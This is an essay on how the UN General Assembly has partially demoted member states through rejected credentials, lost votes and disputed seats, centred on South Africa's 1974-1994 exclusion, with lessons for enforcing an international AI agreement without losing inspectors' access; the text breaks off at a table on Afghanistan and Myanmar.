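# Partial demotion of states: rejected credentials and lost votes at the UN General Assembly, and their use in an AI agreement

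## What a UN member can lose without being expelled

Every member state of the United Nations has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly has never expelled a member, but it has several times taken away some rights of membership. It has refused the delegates a government sent, left a disputed seat undecided for years, and withheld the vote from states that fell too far behind on their dues. These measures can be called partial demotion, because the state loses some rights but remains a member and still has a member's duties.

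The procedures came out of disputes over apartheid, coups and budgets, but they could also be a model for an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI development would need a way to punish a party that broke the rules while keeping their inspectors inside that country.

Expulsion is a poor way to meet both needs. An expelled state has little left to lose by turning away inspectors, who are the people best placed to find out what it is doing. Lost access can also be slow to return. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had still not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. That loss of access followed air strikes rather than a vote in an international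 body, but an expulsion could also leave inspectors shut out.

In a debate on apartheid South Africa, recorded in the United Nations' *2281st Plenary Meeting* (1974), the Philippine delegate argued that keeping South Africa in the UN would set a more dangerous precedent than expelling it, since nearly thirty years of appeals had changed nothing. Earlier in the debate, the French delegate had defended his country's vote against expulsion by asking whether Namibia, which South Africa unlawfully occupied, would become free any sooner if the UN expelled the one government that actually administered it. Anyone who wants to inspect a site in a hostile country has the same difficulty, because they need the government that controls the site to let them in.

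### Membership, representation, participation and voting

When a newspaper reports that the UN has "thrown out" a country, the country may have lost its membership, its representation, its participation or its vote. Membership is the legal bond between the state and the organisation. Representation concerns which government's delegates speak for the state. Participation means taking part in meetings, and voting is a further right that a state can lose while its delegates still attend. An invented country, Karsia, shows how a state can lose some of these without losing the others.

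Suppose Karsia falls so far behind on its dues that it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. It then loses its vote in the Assembly but nothing else, so its delegates keep their seats and can still speak.

Now suppose Karsia has paid, and a group of generals overthrows its president. Both sides send delegates to New York with credentials, documents in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister names the state's delegates to a session. The Assembly seats the president's delegates. Karsia keeps its membership, seat and vote, but the generals who now run the country have no representation in the Assembly.

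A member can be barred from taking part in the Assembly even when nobody disputes who governs it. If the Assembly barred Karsia's delegates from its meetings, Karsia would remain a member with a recognised government and an office in New York. It would also lose its Assembly vote, because it would have no delegate in the room to cast it.

Membership is the hardest of the four to lose alone, because a state that loses it also loses its vote. But an expelled Karsia could still take part in some Security Council discussions. Article 32 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires the Council to invite a non-member to join its discussion of any dispute to which that state is a party, though without a vote.

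The Assembly has once separated participation from membership. After Yugoslavia broke up, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) claimed to continue the old country's membership. In September 1992 the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, decided that the new federation had to apply for membership and could not take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime. The UN's Legal Counsel, its chief lawyer, explained the practical effect in a letter that the Secretary-General circulated as *Adoption of the Agenda and Organization of Work* (United Nations, 1992). The decision neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership, but Belgrade's representatives could not attend the Assembly, its subsidiary bodies or the conferences it convened. Their mission stayed open and could circulate documents, the old flag still flew, and they could still take part in other UN organs.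 The case is a poor precedent, and Sievers and Daws (2017), in *With respect to DPRK, Council recalls its Article 5 power*, describe a general feeling afterwards that it was too peculiar, and had made Yugoslavia's legal status too uncertain, to guide later cases.

Credentials decisions cause the most confusion. Formally, they settle only who represents a state, and when two governments compete for a seat, the winner fills it. But if the Assembly rejects the only delegation presented, there may be nobody left to fill the seat, and the state can lose its participation.

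### Suspension and expulsion under the Charter

The Charter has two formal penalties that affect a member's standing as a whole. Under Article 5, the Assembly may suspend a member "from the exercise of the rights and privileges of membership", but only if the Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against that state. Under Article 6, the Assembly may expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, even if the Council has not previously taken such action against it.

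Both need two decisions. The Council must first recommend the penalty, which takes nine of its fifteen votes. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the recommendation by voting against it. Then, under Article 18, two thirds of the Assembly's members present and voting must agree, which would be 129 if all 193 members voted.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto the recommendation to suspend a state, or the earlier enforcement action that Article 5 requires. It can also veto the restoration of a suspended member's rights, which only the Council can grant. It can use its veto to protect itself too, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on certain decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes, which do not include suspension or expulsion. The United States and China, which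 any serious AI agreement would have to bind, therefore cannot be suspended or expelled unless they consent.

The UN has never used either article. Delegates repeatedly called for South Africa's suspension in the 1970s, but neither the Council nor the Assembly began the procedure, according to the summary of practice in the United Nations' *Article 5*. A proposal to expel South Africa got further. In October 1974 Kenya, Mauritania, Cameroon and Iraq asked the Council to recommend its immediate expulsion, and thirty-eight countries spoke in favour. The draft won ten votes, one more than it needed, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed it. In *Adding to the record a failed 1974 proposal to expel South Africa*, Sievers and Daws (2015) corrected their handbook on Council procedure, in which they had written that the Council had never discussed expelling or suspending a member.

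The United States explained its veto by arguing that pressure works on a state that is present at the UN. "History holds no example of a pariah State that reformed itself in exile," the US delegate told the Council, and he repeated the line to the Assembly two weeks later. The claim is too sweeping to check, and the delegate had reason to put it strongly because he had just protected South Africa. Still, some speakers who had no wish to defend apartheid also saw expulsion as a last resort and wanted to try intermediate steps first.

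The Council has since used Article 5 as a threat. In November 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test, it adopted a resolution with a paragraph that, as Sievers and Daws point out, repeats the article almost word for word without naming it. The Council took no further action under the article.

### Ways round the Security Council

States that wanted to punish a member but could not get past a Security Council veto turned to credentials, which the General Assembly could act on by itself. The Assembly adopts its own rules of procedure under Article 21 of the Charter, and those rules let it accept or reject delegates' credentials on the advice of a nine-member Credentials Committee, without a recommendation from the Security Council.

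There was already a major precedent for treating a question of standing this way. In 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give China's seat to the People's Republic and remove the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government. McWhinney (1976), in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N. General Assembly*, observed that if the Assembly had treated this as one state joining and another leaving, each step would have needed a Security Council recommendation. It needed none because it treated China as a single member with two claimants. McWhinney compared the Assembly to the US Congress, where each chamber judges the qualifications of its own members while a separate article of the Constitution governs the admission of new states. On his reading, a simple majority of those present and voting can reject a delegation even if no rival delegation claims the seat.

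India made the same case in the Assembly in November 1974, two weeks after the triple veto. Its delegate said that refusing to admit South Africa's representatives to one session would neither expel nor suspend South Africa, so the Council had no part in it. The British delegate thought this was a plain evasion. He argued that Articles 9 and 18 give every member a place and a vote in the Assembly, and that excluding a state from the Assembly suspends it, which only the procedure in Article 5 permits. He relied on a 1950 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice that the Assembly cannot admit a state without the Council's recommendation. On this view, the Assembly cannot exclude a state by itself either.

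The Assembly sided with India and kept the South African delegation out. India's argument is strong when two governments claim the same seat, since somebody has to choose between them. But when there is only one delegation, Britain's objection is much harder to answer, because rejecting its credentials has the same effect on the state inside the Assembly as suspension.

Even a supporter of rejecting credentials has called it a "less effective method" than suspension. In the 1985 debate on credentials, according to the United Nations' *Articles 5 and 6*, one delegation complained that the veto had made it impossible to suspend Israel and urged the Assembly to reject Israel's credentials instead.

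Article 19, the rule on unpaid dues, also applies without Council action, and here the Charter itself authorizes the penalty. Any member, including a permanent member of the Council, loses its Assembly vote once its arrears reach two years' dues, unless the Assembly finds that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

### From reprimand to expulsion

*Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) sorts the penalties that international organisations imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine into four levels. Mild measures remove some participation rights or some services, strict ones interrupt services, severe ones suspend all rights and privileges, and the extreme one is expulsion. The UN's procedures fit on a similar scale, with a reprimand as the mildest penalty.

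| Penalty | What the state loses | What the decision takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | Reputation | A resolution |
| Deferral of a credentials dispute | Nothing, for the sitting delegates; the rival government stays out | The Assembly puts off the choice |
| Loss of the vote under Article 19 | Its Assembly vote | Arrears equal to two full years' contributions |
| Loss of services | Loans, technical help, research contracts | Depends on the organisation |
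| Rejection of credentials | Anything from prestige to all participation in the Assembly | An Assembly vote, with no Council recommendation |
| Suspension under Article 5 | All rights and privileges of membership | Earlier Council action, a Council recommendation and two thirds of the Assembly |
| Expulsion under Article 6 | Membership | A Council recommendation and two thirds of the Assembly |

Two of these measures are hard to rank. Deferral ranks low because it leaves the sitting delegates in place, but it can completely exclude a new government that controls the country and wants the seat. The effect of rejection varies because the Assembly has not always enforced it. For several years it rejected South Africa's credentials as a warning but let the delegates stay. Other bodies have enforced rejection. In 2022 the Danube Commission, which oversees shipping on the river, rejected the credentials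 of Russia's representatives and barred them from its meetings without formally suspending Russia.

The order also reflects the penalties' legal severity, which may differ considerably from their practical effect on a state. A cancelled loan might hurt a poor country far more than the loss of its vote.

### Punishment and access

A verification system is the set of declarations, monitoring and inspections that the parties to an agreement use to check that everyone is keeping it. Each state declares what it has and what it is doing. The others test the declaration from a distance using instruments, records and satellite images, then send inspectors to settle any remaining questions. In an AI agreement, the sites might be data centres. The system depends on the host state at nearly every step, including to grant visas, let inspectors in and provide honest paperwork.

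A penalty in an agreement of this kind must therefore hurt the state enough to affect what its government does, and it must not end the inspectors' access.

On the first test, the general record is mixed. In a 2026 explainer for Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted 101 suspensions from international organisations between 1939 and 2022. Almost 80% of the suspended countries later returned, but organisations sometimes readmit a country that has not fully made the changes they asked for. Countries with large economies, oil or powerful regional allies were also less likely to be suspended.

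Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas class suspension as a form of exit, in which a country sheds the responsibilities of membership along with its rights. If that is so, suspending a country could end its duty to accept inspections. The IAEA's lawyers took the opposite view of their own organisation in its *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988). A suspended member would lose its vote and representation in the General Conference, its eligibility for the governing board, and technical and financial assistance, but it would still owe its dues. Its safeguards agreements, the treaties under which IAEA inspectors work, would also stay in force because they do not depend on membership.

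That secures access only formally, and only while the state honours the agreement. But Buscemi found that suspended states often withdraw, because quitting lets their governments save face at home. Russia announced that it was leaving the World Tourism Organization shortly before the other members were due to decide whether to suspend it.

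## Refusing a delegation's credentials: South Africa, 1970 to 1994

South Africa was a member of the United Nations throughout the apartheid era, but from November 1974 to June 1994 it could not take part in the General Assembly. The Assembly kept it out by refusing its delegates' credentials, under rules written for checking paperwork.

### How the Assembly examines credentials

Under rule 27 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, each government sends its delegates' credentials to the Secretary-General, if possible at least a week before the session opens. Under rule 28, the Assembly's President proposes nine members for the Credentials Committee at the start of each session, and the Assembly appoints them. The committee elects its own officers, examines the credentials and reports back to the Assembly.

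Any member state can object to a delegate. Under rule 29, that delegate sits provisionally, with the same rights as other delegates, until the committee has reported and the Assembly has decided. The Assembly decides by voting on the committee's report, which members can amend first. Rule 29 does not cover what happens to the delegate if the Assembly upholds the objection.

In practice the Assembly's President has had to fill that gap. Under the current rules (United Nations, 2025), the President rules on points of order and controls the meeting, but remains under the Assembly's authority. A delegate can appeal against a ruling. In 1974, under rule 71, the appeal went to an immediate vote, and the ruling stood unless a majority of those present and voting overruled it. A President's interpretation of an unclear decision could therefore stand without majority support.

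For most of the UN's first thirty years, credentials mattered little in practice. The political scientist Jhabvala, in *The Credentials Approach to Representation Questions in the U.N. General Assembly*, noted that many arrived late or in the wrong form every year. From the eleventh session, which opened in 1956, the Credentials Committee met only once a session, at the end, when the Assembly had time only to adopt its report. Before November 1974, delegates went on taking part whether the Assembly approved their credentials, rejected them or took no action on them. After the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the Assembly took no action on Hungary's credentials for several years, but members still elected a Hungarian delegate as rapporteur of one of the Assembly's main committees in 1962.

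### Rejection as a warning, 1970 to 1973

Algeria, Liberia and the Soviet Union first challenged South Africa in the Credentials Committee in 1963, according to McWhinney. They argued that the South African government did not represent its people. In 1965 the Assembly took no action on South Africa's credentials. In 1970 ten African states wanted the credentials rejected outright and proposed an amendment to the committee's report.

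The record of the debate, the UN General Assembly's *1901st Plenary Meeting* (1970), shows that delegates who all condemned apartheid disagreed about what the amendment would do. Nigeria, one of its sponsors, denied that it was asking for South Africa's suspension. Malawi's delegate suspected that suspension was the real aim and thought it a mistake, because it would cut the Assembly's last contact with the South African authorities. He reminded the Assembly that South Africa had left the Commonwealth under pressure from Asian and African members and had not changed its policies.

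Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia also opposed both apartheid and the amendment. He pointed out that dictators had seats in the Assembly too, and predicted that four or five demands to expel other states would follow immediately. He then asked the President, the Norwegian jurist Edvard Hambro, what a rejection would mean, and whether everything the South Africans had said in committee would now be out of order.

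The Assembly followed Hambro's reply for the next four years, and later accounts often call it a ruling. Hambro said it was not one, because he did not think a President could give a legally binding interpretation of such a resolution. In his opinion, a vote for the amendment would very strongly condemn South Africa's policies and give its government a solemn warning. But "as it is worded at present", he said, the amendment would not unseat the delegation or affect South Africa's membership rights.

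The Assembly adopted the amendment two days later, on 13 November 1970. It rejected South Africa's credentials again in 1971, 1972 and 1973 (UN General Assembly, 1974), and once more at a special session in spring 1974. The South Africans kept their seats each time.

By 1974 the African states had lost patience with rejections that left South Africa's delegation seated. Speaking for them in the UN General Assembly's *2248th Plenary Meeting* (1974), Uganda's delegate complained that every President since Hambro had delivered the same warning and that South Africa had dismissed it. Nigeria's delegate worried that the Assembly would lose credibility if it kept repeating warnings without acting on them. Such rejections had let members condemn South Africa without a dispute over the Charter, but South Africa had also learned that they had very little effect on it.

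### The exclusion of November 1974

Early in the 1974 session, on 27 September, the Credentials Committee voted 5 to 3, with one abstention, to accept all the credentials it had received so far except South Africa's. This was the first time the committee itself had rejected South Africa's credentials. In previous years the Assembly had done so by amending the committee's report.

Three days later the Assembly approved the report by 98 votes to 23, with 14 abstentions. A separate resolution asking the Security Council to review the UN's relationship with South Africa passed by 125 to 1, with 9 abstentions. Almost every member state was willing to send the matter to the Council, where three permanent members could block it, but a sizeable minority would not reject the credentials.

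In the debate, Nigeria's delegate said the question was more about logic and morality than procedure or law. He asked how South Africa's government could speak for the whole country when only white South Africans could elect the parliament or sit in it. South Africa had brought some delegates of other races for the first time that year, but he replied that they had no right to vote for the parliament at home.

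Even after the September rejection, the delegation stayed in its seat and went on voting without objection. The attempt to expel South Africa followed, and failed on 30 October because of the triple veto. On 12 November Salim Salim of Tanzania, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly's President, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, what the rejection had meant.

Salim had to deal in advance with Article 12 of the Charter, which stops the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is handling it. The Council still had the South African question on its agenda. He argued that the Assembly was considering who could sit in the present session, which was a different matter from the Council's question of whether South Africa should remain a member.

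According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Bouteflika began his ruling by saying that Hambro's opinion had rested on the exact words of the 1970 amendment, and that a differently worded decision might have had a different effect. He added that in 1974 the committee itself had rejected the credentials, so the Assembly had not needed an amendment.

He then turned to rule 29, which gives a challenged delegate a provisional seat until the Assembly decides. He conceded that the text was perhaps not clear enough about what happens afterwards. But the Assembly had refused South Africa's credentials year after year, by ever larger majorities, and he said that treating these refusals as only a way of condemning apartheid would betray its clearly expressed will. Because the refusals were so consistent, he concluded that the Assembly would refuse any delegation the same government sent,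 and that this amounted to refusing to let South Africa take part in its work.

Finally, he limited the ruling to the delegation's position under the Assembly's own rules. It left open the question of South Africa's status as a member, which required a recommendation from the Security Council.

John Scali of the United States appealed against Bouteflika's ruling. Before the vote, Liberia, Tunisia and Tanzania asked Bouteflika to reword the question so that members would vote on his ruling rather than on the American challenge. They presented this as a courtesy to the United States. The Assembly upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

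Those 91 votes and the September majority were each about 80% of the votes cast for or against, which would have met the Charter's two-thirds requirement for suspending a member. The African states lacked only the Security Council recommendation needed for a formal suspension.

The minority included critics of South Africa. Australia had voted in the Council two weeks earlier to expel South Africa from the UN, but it voted against Bouteflika's ruling because it thought a credentials check should establish only whether the official government had issued the document. New Zealand also voted against the ruling, with what its delegate called great reluctance. Malawi and Lesotho, both close neighbours of South Africa, abstained. Nepal voted in favour but put on record that it understood the ruling to cover only that session and not to suspend anybody.

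### Did the Assembly have the power?

The UN's Legal Counsel had answered this question four years earlier, in a short opinion for Hambro that survives in French as the UN General Assembly's *Pouvoirs des représentants à la vingt-cinquième session de l'Assemblée générale* (1970). The argument has four premises:

1. Unless rival claimants want the seat, examining credentials means checking only that they meet the formal conditions of rule 27, such as who issued them.
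2. Taking part in the Assembly's meetings is one of the important rights of membership.
3. Under Article 5 of the Charter, the Assembly cannot suspend those rights without the Council.
4. If the Assembly rejects credentials that are in order, with no rival in sight, so as to keep a member out, it takes away that right without going through Article 5.

The Legal Counsel concluded that rejecting credentials to keep a delegation out would violate the Charter. This did not rule out what Hambro allowed, because the 1970 rejection did not keep South Africa's delegation out.

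Bouteflika answered the argument only indirectly, in effect replying to the fourth premise that he had excluded a delegation from one organ and left South Africa's membership untouched. West Germany's delegate agreed with Britain that such an exclusion was a suspension, even if it was limited and temporary. France, speaking for the nine countries of the European Economic Community, defended the first premise and held that political judgment had no place in checking credentials.

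Two scholars writing soon afterwards sided with the Assembly. McWhinney called the Legal Counsel's position indefensible because it applied the membership rules to a question about who represents a member. He added that only an express Charter provision could take away the Assembly's power to judge credentials.

Jhabvala raised more objections to the argument. He wrote that a government connects the state to its delegate. In his view, suspension acts on the state, while a credentials decision acts on the government or the delegate and leaves the state's rights unchanged. Rule 29 gives him some support, since seating a challenged delegate "provisionally" would be pointless if every challenge had to fail. He also objected to treating rival claimants as a special case. If the Assembly may ask whether a government truly represents its country when two governments are competing for the seat, he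 saw no reason why it could not ask when there is only one.

Jhabvala concluded that the exclusion was legal, but mainly because so little law applied. In 1950 the Assembly had considered several tests for deciding who represents a state, including effective control of its territory and respect for human rights. It adopted none of them and decided instead to judge each case by its circumstances and the Charter's purposes and principles. This left members free to vote as they liked. Jhabvala was uneasy about this and wanted settled rules, so that governments would not face a challenge whenever they quarrelled with their neighbours.

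Other lawyers were less convinced. Jhabvala reports that Abbott, Augusti, Brown and Rode, writing in the *Harvard International Law Journal* in 1975, accepted that the Assembly had a long-recognised power to exclude a delegation after rejecting its credentials. But they had little doubt that Bouteflika's ruling conflicted with a literal reading of Article 5.

The weak point in the Assembly's case is the claim that the state keeps its rights. It keeps them formally, but it needs representatives to exercise them, and the Assembly had announced that it would refuse anyone the South African government sent. Jhabvala himself wrote that the decision "effectively barred South Africa from exercising any membership rights". If he is correct, the Legal Counsel's fourth premise is hard to reject. Nobody asked the International Court of Justice, so the point remains unsettled. The UN General Assembly's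 *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (1995) later called the exclusion a "moral and political decision", which avoids the legal question.

Even the scholars who defended the Assembly did not think it should reject a delegation's credentials for every kind of offence. McWhinney thought it could do so when a government did not represent its people, and apartheid was strong evidence of that. He thought other breaches of the Charter should not normally count, and belonged under the articles on suspension and expulsion. By that test, the South African precedent would be little use against a state that broke an AI agreement, because a government can hide a forbidden training run and still be the undisputed, elected government of its country.

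In 1974 Scali also argued that South Africa was not the only member whose government had not been chosen in free elections open to all adults. He warned that if the UN applied that test consistently, it would shrink to a club of like-minded governments.

### What South Africa lost and kept

| Right or duty | Position after November 1974 |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN | Kept |
| Seat, voice and vote in the Assembly | Lost |
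| Election to other UN bodies | Possible in law, very unlikely in practice |
| Access to the Security Council | Kept |
| Letters to the Secretary-General | Kept |
| Duty to pay dues | Continued, but the government stopped paying |

The ruling applied only to the Assembly, but its effects spread because the Assembly elects the members of many other bodies. Jhabvala pointed out that South Africa was not a permanent member of the Security Council and had no place on the Trusteeship Council, which supervised certain territories on their way to self-government. It could join the remaining organs only if the states that had just excluded it voted it in. Bodies outside the Assembly's control also followed its example. The IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1979) records that the nuclear agency's General Conference rejected South Africa's credentials that December and barred its delegation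 from the meeting.

South Africa could still put its case to the Security Council, as it had during the expulsion debate, and its ministers could still write to the Secretary-General, so it never lost contact with the UN. This contact mattered most over Namibia, which South Africa controlled and where the UN was trying to arrange elections.

Credentials last for one session, so in law Bouteflika's ruling did not bind later Assemblies and the exclusion had to be renewed. South Africa could have presented new credentials every September, but for several years it mostly stayed away. In May 1979 it tried to return to a resumed session, but the Credentials Committee decided by 7 votes to 2 that a communication from its foreign minister did not amount to valid credentials (UN General Assembly, 1979).

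South Africa tried again on 2 March 1981, when the Assembly was about to debate Namibia. Its delegates appeared in the hall that morning, and Cameroon challenged their presence. The President, Rüdiger von Wechmar of West Germany, adjourned the meeting and asked the Credentials Committee to meet that day. The UN General Assembly's *103rd Plenary Meeting* (1981) records that the Assembly had the committee's recommendation by late afternoon. The Assembly then voted to keep the South Africans out.

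In 1981 the General Assembly excluded South Africa's delegation in an afternoon. In 1974 it had taken more than six weeks, and a contested ruling, to turn the rejection of the delegation's credentials into an exclusion.

South Africa's ambassador never gave the speech he had prepared for the debate. *Southern Africa Record Number 23* (1981), a collection of documents from the South African Institute of International Affairs, includes it, together with a letter of 6 March in which Foreign Minister R. F. Botha protested to the Secretary-General about the "illegal exclusion". The Assembly still approved another of the committee's recommendations against South Africa that September, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1981.

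The Christian Science Monitor had no sympathy for apartheid, but its editorial *UN* said the March vote had done harm and called it "doubtful legality and undoubted hypocrisy". South Africa was resisting UN-supervised elections in Namibia on the ground that the UN could not be impartial, and the Assembly had now given it another excuse by opening a debate on Namibia without one of the main parties. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because the inspectors' claim to be neutral is weaker if the body that sends them has just refused to hear the state they are inspecting.

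### Readmission and the unpaid dues

South Africa held its first election open to all races in April 1994. On 23 June the Assembly invited it by consensus to resume its place, without a new application for membership. South Africa had never stopped being a member, so its return did not need the Security Council's approval and no permanent member could veto it. A state that the Assembly had formally suspended could not have returned so easily, because only the Council can restore its rights.

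South Africa remained liable for its UN dues after its delegation's credentials were rejected, but the apartheid government refused to pay them. The Algerian delegate who introduced the settlement of this debt in the UN General Assembly's *93rd plenary meeting* (1995) said that the government had refused in retaliation for the rejection. Mandela's government asked not to inherit the debt. On 15 December 1995 the Assembly adopted resolution 50/83 without a vote, agreeing that the contributions for 30 September 1974 to 23 June 1994 were no longer payable.

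The sum was $94.8 million, made up of $53.9 million for the regular budget and $40.9 million for peacekeeping. The other members covered most of it by giving up about $93.5 million in budget surpluses that the UN would otherwise have credited to them. South Africa waived about $1.3 million of its own credits. Its delegate also promised an extra voluntary contribution for peacekeeping in Africa, according to the United Nations' *South Africa's 1974-1994 Assessments No Longer Due and Payable* (1995).

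Delegates gave different reasons for forgiving the debt. Norway's delegate said the arrears resulted directly from the exclusion and were part of the cost of fighting apartheid, which all members should share. Singapore's stressed the burden on the new South African economy. Almost everyone agreed that such forgiveness must never happen again. The resolution in substance rules out its use as a precedent "under any circumstances". The European Union asked for a clear procedure for states that say they cannot pay for reasons beyond their control.

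They had good reason to worry. In law, South Africa's duties continued while its rights were cut, as partial demotion is meant to ensure. In practice, the government stopped paying its contributions as soon as it lost the right to take part in the General Assembly, and after twenty years the other members covered the unpaid amount. Although it is easy to sympathise with a democratic government that refused to pay for its predecessor's defiance, an AI agreement that relied on a demoted state's contributions to fund its inspections would have to plan for those payments to stop.

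### Did exclusion change South African policy?

In 1995 Swaziland's delegate credited the Assembly's action in 1974 with eliminating apartheid, and Singapore's called the outcome a resounding victory for the UN. These speeches are poor evidence of cause and effect, because they were given at a celebration by governments that had supported the Assembly's policy.

The timing counts against any strong claim that the exclusion changed South Africa's behaviour. Apartheid lasted almost two decades after it. In 1981 South Africa still occupied Namibia and was still disputing the terms on which the territory could vote. If losing the seat had hurt the government badly enough to have that effect, some sign of it should have appeared in the first few years.

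South Africa showed a few conciliatory signs in late 1974, before the exclusion. Tunisia's delegate observed in the November debate that South Africa had said it intended to solve the Namibian problem, and that its prime minister had told the Senate in October that he would work for peace in southern Africa. The prime minister had also asked for six months to show a change. The threat of expulsion may have encouraged this, but the Tunisian delegate gave another reason. South Africa had just lost its main ally in the region, he argued, because Portugal's dictatorship had fallen and its African colonies were on their way to independence.

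Over the following years South Africa also faced an arms embargo, trade and financial sanctions, an armed liberation movement, strikes and uprisings at home, and the end of the Cold War. Norway told the Assembly that it alone had spent more than $200 million supporting the anti-apartheid movement. Nobody can separate the effect of exclusion from the Assembly from the effects of these other pressures. At most, the record shows that exclusion added to South Africa's isolation and gave its opponents official backing when they argued that the government did not speak for the country.

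The record also does not prove the opposite view, held by Canada and the United States in 1974, that keeping South Africa in the Assembly would have worked better. Keeping it there had achieved little in the years before its exclusion.

The exclusion worked well as a way to deny the South African government legitimacy. It took little effort to maintain, survived two attempts to reverse it, and ended promptly when the reason for it had gone. There is little evidence that it forced the government to do anything.

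### Israel and the American threat

The South African precedent worried other governments that had many enemies in the Assembly, above all Israel's. Jhabvala noted that some Arab states had begun to register objections to Israel's credentials in spring 1974, before Bouteflika's ruling. At first these were only reservations for the record, but in 1982 Iran and others tried to have the credentials rejected.

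In October 1982, before the Assembly could vote, US Secretary of State George Shultz announced that if the Assembly excluded Israel, the United States would stop taking part in it and withhold its payments until Israel's rights were restored. The United States was then paying a quarter of the UN's regular budget.

The Assembly never voted on the merits of Iran's challenge to Israel's credentials. Finland, on behalf of the Nordic countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the Iranian proposal, and the motion passed by a wide margin. Israel's opponents tried again in later sessions and were blocked by the same procedure. Delegates who wanted to keep Israel in could vote for the motion without defending Israel's conduct or addressing the 1970 legal opinion.

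Washington's threat was probably not the only reason. Israel's government was elected, so it was harder to argue that it did not represent its own population, the argument that had counted most against South Africa. Some members also disliked the 1974 precedent. But the threat showed a limit of rejecting credentials. A permanent member cannot use its legal veto to block the rejection, but it can still threaten to withhold its money or leave. The United States or China could put the same pressure on any AI body that depended on it for funding, computer chips or technical staff, whether to protect itself or an ally.

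### Yugoslavia in 1992

The next delegation the Assembly barred from its work was Yugoslavia's, in September 1992, and this time the members went through the Security Council. The Assembly adopted the decision by 127 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions. The practical result looked much like South Africa's, but the legal basis differed. The members disputed Belgrade's claim to the former Yugoslavia's seat, so they did not have to challenge the credentials of its delegates.

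The case was easier in one respect, because no permanent member vetoed the recommendation and the members did not need a way around the Council. But even with the Council's support, they did not invoke Article 5.

Yugoslavia also regained its place differently. South Africa was invited back, whereas Yugoslavia had to give up its claim to be the old state and apply for admission as a new member. It applied only after Slobodan Milošević fell from power in October 2000, and it was admitted on 1 November. For eight years his government had preferred an uncertain partial membership to applying, so here too the loss of a place in the Assembly did not by itself make the government do what members had demanded.

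### Russia and Israel since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived interest in rejecting credentials, since Russia can veto its own suspension. Ukraine has also questioned Russia's right to its seat, arguing that Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in 1991 without a new application. Critics of Israel's war in Gaza have called on the Assembly to treat Israel as it treated South Africa.

Neither the campaign against Russia nor the one against Israel led to an Assembly vote to refuse credentials in the sessions that opened in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Assembly accepted both delegations' credentials along with most others. The 1974 argument would be awkward to apply to Russia, because the complaint is about what its government has done to another country, and no rival government claims its seat. Israel still has an ally that has promised to leave the Assembly if Israel loses its place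 there. Since large majorities have condemned both states' conduct in other resolutions, the lack of a credentials vote suggests that many governments will condemn a state by name but hesitate to reopen a procedure that others could later use against them.

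## Choosing between two governments for one seat: Afghanistan and Myanmar

When the Assembly excluded South Africa, no rival government was asking for the seat, so the country had no delegates there for almost twenty years. Afghanistan and Myanmar each have two authorities that claim to speak for the state. In both countries an armed force took power in 2021, and diplomats from the government it overthrew stayed in New York. If the Assembly picks one side, or leaves the existing delegates in place, it demotes a government while the state stays represented.

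In both countries the side without the seat is the one that holds the capital.

### Effective control and resolution 396 (V)

One way to choose is to seat whichever side runs the country. *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* (Amirfar, Zamour and Pickard, 2022) describes a memorandum that the UN's lawyers wrote in March 1950, when Communists and Nationalists both claimed to represent China. The lawyers started from Article 4 of the Charter, which requires a new member to be able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership. Only a government with actual power can do that, so they concluded that the UN should ask which claimant exercises effective authority over the territory and is habitually obeyed by most of the people.

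Member states tried to write their own test that autumn. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Political Committee* (1950), Cuba proposed four criteria: authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, the ability and willingness to meet international obligations, and respect for human rights. Britain proposed a test that required control and obedience across nearly all the territory, both of which had to look permanent. A sub-committee reduced the proposals to three factors for members to consider: how far the new authority controlled the territory and had the population's acceptance, whether it was willing to meet the state's Charter obligations, and how far it had come to power through internal processes.

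On 28 November 1950 Egypt moved to delete all three factors, and the committee agreed by 27 votes to 13, with 14 abstentions. Britain voted for deletion, as did the Soviet Union and India, although Britain had proposed a control test. The United States, Cuba and Nationalist China voted to keep the factors. South Africa voted to delete them, which helped give the Assembly the discretion it used against South Africa in 1974.

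The surviving text became resolution 396 (V), which passed by 36 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950). The resolution contains the open formula that made Jhabvala uneasy, which is to judge each case by its circumstances and the Charter's purposes. It also recommends that other UN bodies take account of the "attitude" the Assembly adopts. The sub-committee had written "decision", but Belgium persuaded the committee to change the word. The resolution declares that the Assembly's attitude does not by itself affect any member's direct relations with the state concerned, so a government can accept a delegation in New York without recognising whoever sent it.

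Under the British test, the Taliban would probably have received Afghanistan's seat soon after August 2021. Myanmar's seat might have gone to nobody, because the military has been fighting a civil war and falls short of controlling nearly all the territory. The Assembly's formula allows these results but also the opposite ones.

Amirfar and her colleagues infer from past cases that the Credentials Committee often starts with which government has effective control, but presumes that the previous session's delegates will continue and gives some weight to democratic legitimacy and human rights. They have to infer this because the committee meets in private, publishes no record of its meetings and almost never gives reasons. They disclose that they belong to a legal team that advised a member of Myanmar's ousted government, and a presumption of continuity benefits that government.

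### The four possible decisions

| Decision | Who sits | Who is demoted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
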